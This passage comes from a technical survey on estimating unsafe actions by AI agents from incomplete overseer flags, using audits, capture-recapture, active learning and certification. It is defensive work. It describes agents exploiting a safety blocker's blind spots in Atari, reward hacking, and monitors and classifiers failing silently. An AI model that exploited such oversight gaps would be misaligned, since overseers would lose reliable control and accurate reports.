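Gallego interprets the boat-race result as reward hacking, in which an agent raises its visible reward while doing worse at the real goal. But in the run with round-by-round figures, the visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 to −5. The agent seems to have tried a bad strategy and kept using it. A version of EPO-Safe that received one accurate warning signal per attempt made a similar change in the second round but recovered in the third.

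These results suggest that accurate warnings can correct a drift that visible reward alone doesn't correct. They don't show that the false reassurance caused the drift, because no comparison agent reviewed its rewards without being told there were no warnings. They also provide little evidence about an overseer who catches some hazards and misses others.

### States that the log does not cover

The problem is worse for actions that the agent has never taken. Suppose the company now lets the server agent edit firewall rules. The log contains no firewall edits, so it is consistent with any values of p and e. For deletions, the log at least fixed the product of p and e at 18%, so at least 18% of deletions were unsafe.

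A classifier still outputs a number for a type of action that never appeared in its training data. In a logistic regression with a separate weight for each type of action, training has never adjusted the weight for firewall edits, so the prediction depends on the model's baseline, which reflects how rarely the overseer flags anything. If the baseline is the overall flag rate of 2% and the engineer divides it by c = 0.4, the estimated danger is 5%. That is below the 10% limit, so the agent is allowed to edit firewall rules simply because nobody has data about them. A neural network with more features could err in either direction, but it starts from the same low baseline because flags are rare, unless the engineer gives more weight to flagged examples.

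Learning from safe demonstrations can instead make unfamiliar actions look dangerous. PUCL, for example, treats distance from the demonstrations as a sign of danger. Engineers can also build in this caution deliberately. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, study a robot with a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions, using a learned model to predict what each action will lead to. In one example, the model was trained without any examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. It predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would have let the car proceed.

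Their remedy is to train several prediction networks on the same data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in unfamiliar ones, so the filter treats large differences as a failure to avoid. They set the threshold using held-out familiar data, so that the filter rarely treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

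| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

A filter that treated unfamiliarity as danger allowed a third fewer failures than one that avoided only known failures, but it overrode five times as many actions. A cruder measure of unfamiliarity, which does not separate ordinary randomness from lack of knowledge, prevented slightly more failures but left the task unfinished in more than a quarter of runs. In a simpler test with a simulated car, loosening the filter's threshold lowered the share of unsafe states it recognized from 95% to 43%.

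*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting how cautious the robot is while it operates. The system compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and assumes a wider range of possible outcomes when recent predictions have been poor. This can detect errors in the model's predictions of how the world behaves, but not that a correctly predicted outcome is harmful.

Neither approach would help with permission changes in the running example. The log contains 1,000 of them, so they are familiar and the agent can predict their immediate effects, but it cannot identify the unsafe ones. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model's predictions can be wrong even in situations it classifies as familiar.

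### An early demonstration in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a learned constraint on agents that kept exploring. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe". The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, using the frames where the person hadn't intervened as safe examples. The Blocker then replaced the person for the next 12 to 24 hours, while the agent played at full speed.

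A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Pong, it even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. A catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. Dying at the right moment benefits agents because it lets them repeat the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

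The researchers suggest that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. They say the agent was in effect searching at random for the Blocker's mistakes. Random behavior would seldom reach this error, but it became common because it increased the agent's reward. The rarity of flagged examples doesn't fully explain the failure, since the researchers gave catastrophic and safe examples equal total weight in training.

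They then looked for errors in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The labels had needed correction even though the overseers were two of the researchers, who watched every frame for a hazard they had defined themselves. The improved rate is still one death per 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over 16 million frames.

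Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them did not produce a reliably safe agent either. Agents that received a large negative reward for catastrophes never stopped causing them completely. Saunders and colleagues tracked one agent that had already mastered Pong. As it continued to train, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a dangerous position varied between one in a billion and three in ten, because it was forgetting the danger for lack of recent examples. The hazard can therefore return after a long period without flags.

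Collecting examples for a classifier also takes longer when the agent is safer. In Pong, the person spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one catastrophic action in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took around four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, catastrophic actions appeared about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching.

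### Why the failure is silent

The researchers could see that the Blocker had failed in Road Runner because deaths in the game are easy to count. A server company has only its overseer's flags to detect failures. If the classifier learned from the same overseer, it tends to permit the hazardous actions that the overseer doesn't recognize, and the overseer then doesn't flag those actions when the agent takes them.

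The running example shows how this can hide an error. Under SCAR with c = 0.4, the classifier predicts 50 hazards in the next 1,000 permission changes, and therefore 20 flags. There are actually 200 hazards, but the overseer flags only a tenth of them, which also gives 20 flags. An engineer who compares predicted with actual flags would see an exact match and conclude that the classifier works.

The classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning of mistakes either. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They then distorted the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. The chance of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from at least 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell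 only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the classifier's boundary, and a distortion can move an embedding to the wrong side and still leave it far from the boundary.

The distortions were artificial and may have been larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes the distortion that caused the collapse as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, which would rotate an embedding by about 31 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not that small updates to a language model cause this.

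*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) identifies a more general limit in image classifiers. The usual confidence score responds to some changes in an image's features but barely responds to others. Shin and Kim add a check on whether the image's remaining features are typical of the class the classifier chose. The added check matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions.

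Another approach is to monitor the classifier's scores over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if their distribution changes. The system then tries to adjust the classifier and lets it abstain on uncertain cases, but this repair often failed in the paper's tests. In the server example, an alarm could reveal that the agent was making many more permission changes. But if the company started storing customer records in the same folders, each permission change would become more dangerous without triggering an alarm, because the recorded features and scores would stay the same.

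Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) instead estimates from a classifier's internal activity how likely each decision is to conflict with the deployer's policy. Correcting the doubtful decisions caught up to 81% of the unsafe content the classifiers had missed, and the same estimates helped detect changes in the incoming data. This works if the system has reliable examples of what the policy forbids. If the server company took those examples from which changes its overseer did and didn't flag, the correction would learn to treat most unsafe permission changes as acceptable.

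## Evidence that can confirm an action safe

Flags never give the agent a confirmed example of a safe action. To get one, the engineer needs someone to examine an action, judge it "safe" or "unsafe", and record the verdict in either case.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to draw unflagged actions at random and have an expert examine each one. If a share p of the unflagged actions is unsafe and the expert recognizes every hazard, the probability of finding no unsafe actions in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this is below 5% whenever p is above about 1%, so finding none in 300 puts an upper limit of about 1% on p at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after finding none in n actions is roughly 3/n.

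In the running example, 3.1% of the silent actions are unsafe, so 300 audits should find about nine hazards. That scales up to roughly 300 unflagged hazards in the whole log, with a typical error of about 100. Adding the 200 flags gives α = 5% and c = 0.4, which the flag count alone could not separate. This requires no assumption about the overseer's habits, because the expert audits a random sample of the silent actions.

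The limit applies only to the population the engineer sampled. A 1% limit on 9,800 silent actions allows 98 hazards. All 98 could be permission changes, in which case one in ten permission changes would be unsafe. The limit doesn't cover firewall edits if the log had none, or the agent's behavior after an update. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits.

Auditing the most suspicious actions finds more hazards per hour but doesn't show how common hazards are among the other actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on how well AI developers understand automated research, recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling so that auditors can track trends.

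### Auditing each type separately

A random sample of 300 silent actions would include about 245 from the harmless "everything else" group, 30 permission changes and 25 deletions. The engineer could instead audit a stratified sample of 100 from each group, which should find about 18 hazards among the permission changes and 15 among the deletions. To estimate the total, the engineer weights each audited action by the number of silent actions it represents, which is 9.8 for a permission change, 8.2 for a deletion and 80 for anything else. Stratifying reduces the estimate's typical error from about 100 hazards to about 50.

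The drawback is less certainty about the largest group. Even if 100 audits there find no unsafe actions, the unsafe rate could still be 3%, or about 240 unsafe actions among 8,000.

Auditing by type can also be used to estimate the flagging probability for each type. If an audit of 100 unflagged permission changes finds 18 unsafe, the overseer missed about 176 unsafe changes in total. Adding the 20 it flagged gives about 196, so it flagged about 10% of the unsafe changes. Allowing for sampling error, the flagging probability is between about 7% and 15%.

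This result helps distinguish between explanations that fit the flags equally well. The audit should find about 3 hazards if every hazard had the same chance of being flagged, and 8 if the true values of p and e were swapped. Even with the values swapped, it would find 18 or more only about once in 800 repeats of the audit. The low end of the estimated unsafe rate for permission changes is 13.5%, which is above the 10% limit, so a hundred audits are enough to keep these changes out of the safe set.

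Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used stratified audits to measure how much automated monitors miss. The monitors scanned records of AI agents taking tests, looking for flaws in the tests. People then checked a sample of both flagged and unflagged records, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark. In the reweighted results, one monitor had caught 70% of the cases in which the agent had access to the answers, and another 42%.

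When hazards are rare, such rates are hard to measure precisely. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases, which means checking about 1,000 records if one in ten has the flaw. They struggled to reach 100 even with stratified sampling.

### What the auditor can recognize

After a clean audit, an auditor who recognizes only a share r of hazards has to divide the upper limit on the unsafe rate by r. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a perfect reviewer needs about 59 clean records to rule out an unsafe rate of 5%, and a reviewer who misses half the hazards needs about 119. They warn that their own human graders may have missed flaws.

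Suppose the server company asked its original overseer to audit 100 silent permission changes. If the overseer again had a 10% chance of noticing each hazard, the audit would find about 2 of the 18 hazards among them, and the engineer would estimate 18 missed hazards in the log instead of 180. If the overseer didn't know which permissions were dangerous, the audit would find none. The auditor needs information the overseer lacked, such as a list of everyone who gained access to each folder.

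False alarms matter too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the rate that an imperfect labeler reports when the true rate is θ:

reported rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

where f is the chance of calling a safe item unsafe. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.02, an audit of the silent actions would report 4.7% instead of 3.1%, or about 460 missed hazards instead of 300. Below a true rate of f/(1 − r + f), here 16.7%, false alarms outnumber misses and the estimate is too high.

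The engineer can reverse the formula by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by r − f. This requires knowing r and f for the audited actions, and the paper warns that rates measured on a convenient sample may not apply to them. If the company has people check an automated auditor, their errors also affect the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for those errors when the human error rates are known and the person and the machine err independently. Their errors are not independent if they tend to make mistakes on the same actions.

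### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same actions can estimate how many hazards both of them missed, even if neither is reliable. The method is called capture–recapture, after its use in counting animals. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes a version for two proofreaders to George Pólya. Suppose the first reviewer flags n₁ hazards, the second flags n₂, and m are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently, the second should catch the same share of the first's hazards as of all N hazards. So m/n₁ = n₂/N, and

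N = n₁n₂/m.

In the running example, suppose a second reviewer has the same flagging probabilities as the overseer. Each flags 180 deletions and 20 permission changes. Both flag about 108 of the same deletions (300 × 0.6²) and 2 of the same permission changes (200 × 0.1²). The estimate is 200 × 200/110 ≈ 364 hazards, but there are actually 500.

The reviewers are independent on any given hazard but not across the whole log, because a hazard that one of them catches is more likely to be an easy one. For two such reviewers, the estimate tends toward

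N × c²/(c² + variance of e),

which is too low whenever e varies. Treating the types separately removes the problem here, giving 180²/108 = 300 for deletions and 20²/2 = 200 for permission changes. But the second figure rests on only two shared flags. With one it would be 400, and with three it would be 133. In about 13% of cases the reviewers would share none, and the formula would divide by zero.

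Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids division by zero and corrects a bias in small samples. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to two classifiers that flagged 49 and 56 markets out of 2,000, with 30 in common. The estimate is 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104 that covers only chance error. The paper treats the result as a diagnostic because the estimate is too low when the classifiers tend to catch the same items.

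A blind spot shared by both reviewers lowers the estimate more than uneven detection does. If neither reviewer ever flags a permission change, the estimate is 300, which omits the other 200 hazards. Reviewers with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. If the second reviewer caught 10% of unsafe deletions and 60% of unsafe permission changes, the two would share only 30 flags, and the estimate would be 1,000.

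False flags also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares false flags to the "ghost" animals in ecological counts, which appear when a genetic test misidentifies a sample. A ghost is counted as a marked animal but is never caught again.

Using several AI models as reviewers doesn't guarantee independent judgments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data as a likely reason.

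A second reviewer who works from different evidence is more useful. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the same calculation, capture–recapture, to a different gap, estimating how many agent actions were missing from every log. The study replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the components that collect the logs. With two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, but in only 10 without the final-state record. Integrity checks excluded another 23 runs.

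Theodoro also simulated logs that lost a fifth more records for operations that couldn't be detected from the final state. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals hardly widened. The output would have looked normal to an engineer, who would have had to examine how the logs were collected to find the fault.

### Choosing which actions to ask about

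In random audits, many reviews go to actions whose safety is hardly in doubt. In active learning, the agent chooses which examples to ask about. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study this with an expert who can only confirm positives, which here are unsafe actions. If the agent asks about an unsafe action, the expert confirms that it is unsafe with probability ω and otherwise gives no answer. The expert also gives no answer whenever the action is safe.

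The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules, each dividing actions into safe and unsafe, and assumes that one of them is correct. It also needs the unsafe rate α:

1. Draw a large unlabeled sample, and discard every rule that calls noticeably more than a share α of it unsafe.
2. Draw new actions one at a time, skipping those on which all the remaining rules agree.
3. Ask the expert about each disputed action. If the expert confirms that it is unsafe, discard every rule that calls it safe. If there is no answer, keep all the rules.
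4. Stop when the remaining rules disagree on at most a share ε of actions, and use any one of them.

The algorithm learns which actions are safe from the cap in the first step, never from the lack of a flag. A rule may classify at most a share α of actions as unsafe, so once confirmed hazards make up that share, it must classify all other actions as safe. The cap also prevents a rule from having many more false alarms than misses. Confirmed hazards can therefore control both kinds of error, even though they reveal only misses.

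With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share ε of actions, after a number of queries proportional to at most

ln(1/ε) × θ² × [d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ω.

Here d measures how complex the rules are. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how many actions can be in dispute among rules that are all close to the truth. At least 1 in 4θ disputed actions is unsafe, and the expert confirms a share ω of those, so each confirmation takes at most 4θ/ω queries on average, which explains the factor 1/ω. The learner needs six times as many queries with an expert who detects 10% of hazards as with one who detects 60%.

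The guarantee depends on using the right α. An engineer who set α to the 3.3% estimated from the most heavily flagged group would discard the correct rule in the first step, because that rule classifies 5% of actions as unsafe.

It also assumes that ω is the same for every hazard, which is the SCAR assumption. If ω varies but never falls below some minimum ω_min, the engineer can use ω_min in the formula and make more queries. A rule that misses a share q of the disputed actions then survives n queries with probability at most (1 − ω_min × q)ⁿ.

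If the expert never recognizes an unsafe permission change, no number of queries is enough. If the log has the features to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, the expert's answers would rule out neither the correct rule nor a rule that permits every permission change. These rules disagree on 2% of actions, so with a target error below 2%, the algorithm would keep querying the expert forever, which would at least alert the engineer.

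Mansouri and colleagues also give a version for an unknown α, but it could fail without warning. It first estimates ω from actions that every remaining rule classifies as unsafe. If disputed actions then receive too few confirmations, it treats hazards as rarer than first assumed and lowers the cap. If the expert were silent on permission changes, the cap would fall below 5%, and the algorithm would discard the correct rule and end up permitting all such changes. This version can also need many more queries, because part of its bound grows with 1/α², which is 400 when α = 0.05.

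Both versions assume that no action ever occurs twice. If a common action gets no answer, asking about it again gives the learner no new information. Mansouri and colleagues suggest letting the learner decline to classify such actions, but their proof doesn't cover this.

### Labels for both safe and unsafe actions

An expert who answers "safe" as well as "unsafe" supports much stronger guarantees. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use such answers to certify training data for simulated robots. A run counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. The procedure has five steps:

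1. Train a model on pairs of short clips, labeled only with which clip is safer, and use it to score every recorded run.
2. Draw 200 runs at random and label each one as within the budget or over it.
3. Select the 15% of runs with the best scores, and test whether the labels rule out an unsafe share above 25%.
4. If the test succeeds, select more runs and test again, continuing up to the best 70%. Keep the last selection that passed. If the first test fails, issue no certificate.
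5. Train a policy to copy the selected runs.

About 30 of the 200 labeled runs fall in the first selection, which passes only if at most 4 of them are unsafe. The test doesn't depend on the scoring model being accurate, though a poor model makes a certificate less likely.

The procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a certificate for a selection that exceeds the limit. This is a weaker guarantee than saying that 90% of certificates are correct. On one task, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of simulated repeats, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting how often the procedure would issue a certificate for the same data.

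The method certified 4 of the 15 main tasks. The trained policies stayed within budget on 12, including some it had not certified. The certificate describes only the training data, so it doesn't show whether the policy itself is safe. In a task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the runs that the policy copied were unsafe, well inside the limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. All the labels came from the simulator, so the study doesn't show how human labeling mistakes would affect the result.

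A set of actions can also be correctly certified and still contain a type of action that is often unsafe. In the running example, the safe set that wrongly includes permission changes has 9,000 actions, of which 200, or 2.2%, are unsafe. In about 70% of attempts, an engineer with labels for 200 random actions from this set could certify that at most 5% of it is unsafe. The certificate would be correct, but a fifth of the permission changes would be unsafe, and the agent might later make many more permission changes. The engineer would need a separate certificate for each type of action.

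*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that guarantees the safety of the agent's actions. SABRE keeps a set of candidate safety rules, and between runs an expert labels actions as safe or unsafe. The agent takes an action only if every rule consistent with the labels permits it. Within that restriction, it deliberately visits states where some of these rules permit an action and others forbid it, so that the expert can label that action. Each "safe" label eliminates the rules that forbid the action, and the set of permitted actions grows.

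SABRE never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterward, if the correct rule is among the candidates, the labels are right, and the agent begins with a policy known to be safe, such as not moving. In a small simulated test, the expert labeled about 0.2% of the state-action pairs that the agent encountered, and the agent earned nearly the best possible reward without taking any unsafe actions.

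A server agent's safe starting policy could be to hand the task to an administrator. But if the engineer labeled unflagged actions "safe", 300 of the labels would be wrong, and the first wrong one could eliminate the correct rule. The log would also need enough detail that a safe action and an unsafe one never have the same recorded features.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for noisy judgments. Evaluators judge whether each response is harmless, and the method uses their judgments to keep the policy a safe distance from the constraint limit during training. With high probability, every policy it tries meets the constraint on average, although individual responses may still be harmful. The method needs a safe starting policy and a known relation between how harmless a response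 is and how likely evaluators are to judge it harmless.

When the permitted error ε is small, the number of human judgments needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε⁸, so halving the error requires about 256 times as many. In a test that trained eight parameters of a language model, the method never tried an unsafe policy, while 43.5% of a competing method's policies appeared to break the constraint. Each run could use about 79 million judgments of harmlessness (300 rounds of 1,024 responses, with 256 judgments per response), which was feasible only because a program simulated the evaluators.

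### Separating "not reviewed" from "no objection"

An easier improvement is to record which actions somebody looked at. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a log in which every step has a monitor field with the value "none", "observed" or "terminated". An ordinary flag log has no entry for either of the first two, so it can't distinguish them.

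The flagging probability is the product of two others: the chance that the overseer reviews an unsafe action, and the chance that they then flag it. A review mark reveals the first but not the second. The overseer's 10% rate for permission changes could arise in two very different ways:

| What the overseer did | Unsafe share of reviewed, unflagged changes | Unsafe share of unreviewed changes |
|---|---|---|
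| Reviewed a random 100 and recognized every hazard | 0% (of 80) | 20% (of 900) |
| Reviewed all 1,000 and recognized a tenth of the hazards | 18.4% (of 980) | – |

In the first case, the mark confirms 80 changes as safe and lets the engineer treat the reviews as a random audit to estimate the unsafe rate among the other 900. In the second case, the mark adds nothing. The log shows which changes the overseer reviewed, but only an audit by someone more capable than the overseer can show how reliable the reviews are.

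In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had an AI reviewer look for faulty reference answers in a database-query benchmark, and two experts then checked its work without seeing its verdicts. The experts found faults in 54.8% of the cases the AI had flagged and in 20.0% of a comparison group it had examined but not flagged, so the absence of a flag did not confirm that an answer was correct.

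The "observed" mark is also easy to record falsely. If a user approves a permission request without reading it, the request would still count as "observed" unless the log includes something about the review, such as how long it took.

### Asking or declining in new states

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe can ask first or decline to act. Bennett and colleagues discuss a simple version, in which the agent switches to its known safe policy and asks the expert whenever it reaches an uncertain state. This protects the agent, but they point out that the number of questions it will ask has no clear limit.

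Asking a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough hazards. With the penalties used earlier, forbidding all 1,000 permission changes incurs a penalty of 800 for needless blocks. If the agent asks about each change and the reviewer catches a share r of the 200 hazards, the penalty is 1,800 × (1 − r), plus the reviewer's time. Even ignoring that time, asking beats forbidding only if the reviewer catches more than 56% of the hazards. The overseer in the example catches 10%. At one minute per request, the 1,000 requests would also take almost 17 hours, and reviewers tend to become less careful as requests accumulate.

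An engineer can reduce the number of questions by letting the agent act alone when its classifier is confident. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, uses labeled examples to set the required confidence so that the expected rate of acting wrongly stays below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues cite a result that a method that makes no assumptions about the data must decline at least (μ − t)/(1 − t) of decisions, where μ is the share that would be wrong and t is the limit. For permission changes, with μ = 20% and t = 10%, the minimum is 11%, which is achievable only if every declined change is a hazard. An agent that knows only the type of action would have to decline many more.

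The limit is only as accurate as the labels used to set it. Liu and colleagues calibrated systems that write database queries to return wrong answers at most 10% of the time, using a common automatic check to label answers as right or wrong. When experts judged the answers, two of the systems were wrong 20.0% and 17.2% of the time.

The method also assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones, so it gives no assurance about a type of action that the agent has never taken. The server agent would therefore have to ask about every firewall edit at first. If the company permits types of action that are unsafe less than 10% of the time, it could let the agent edit firewall rules without asking after 29 consecutive reviews find no hazard, at 95% confidence, or after 59 if the reviewer misses half of the hazards. Those first edits would have to be typical of later ones, and the company would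 need to start again if the agent began editing rules on a different kind of network.
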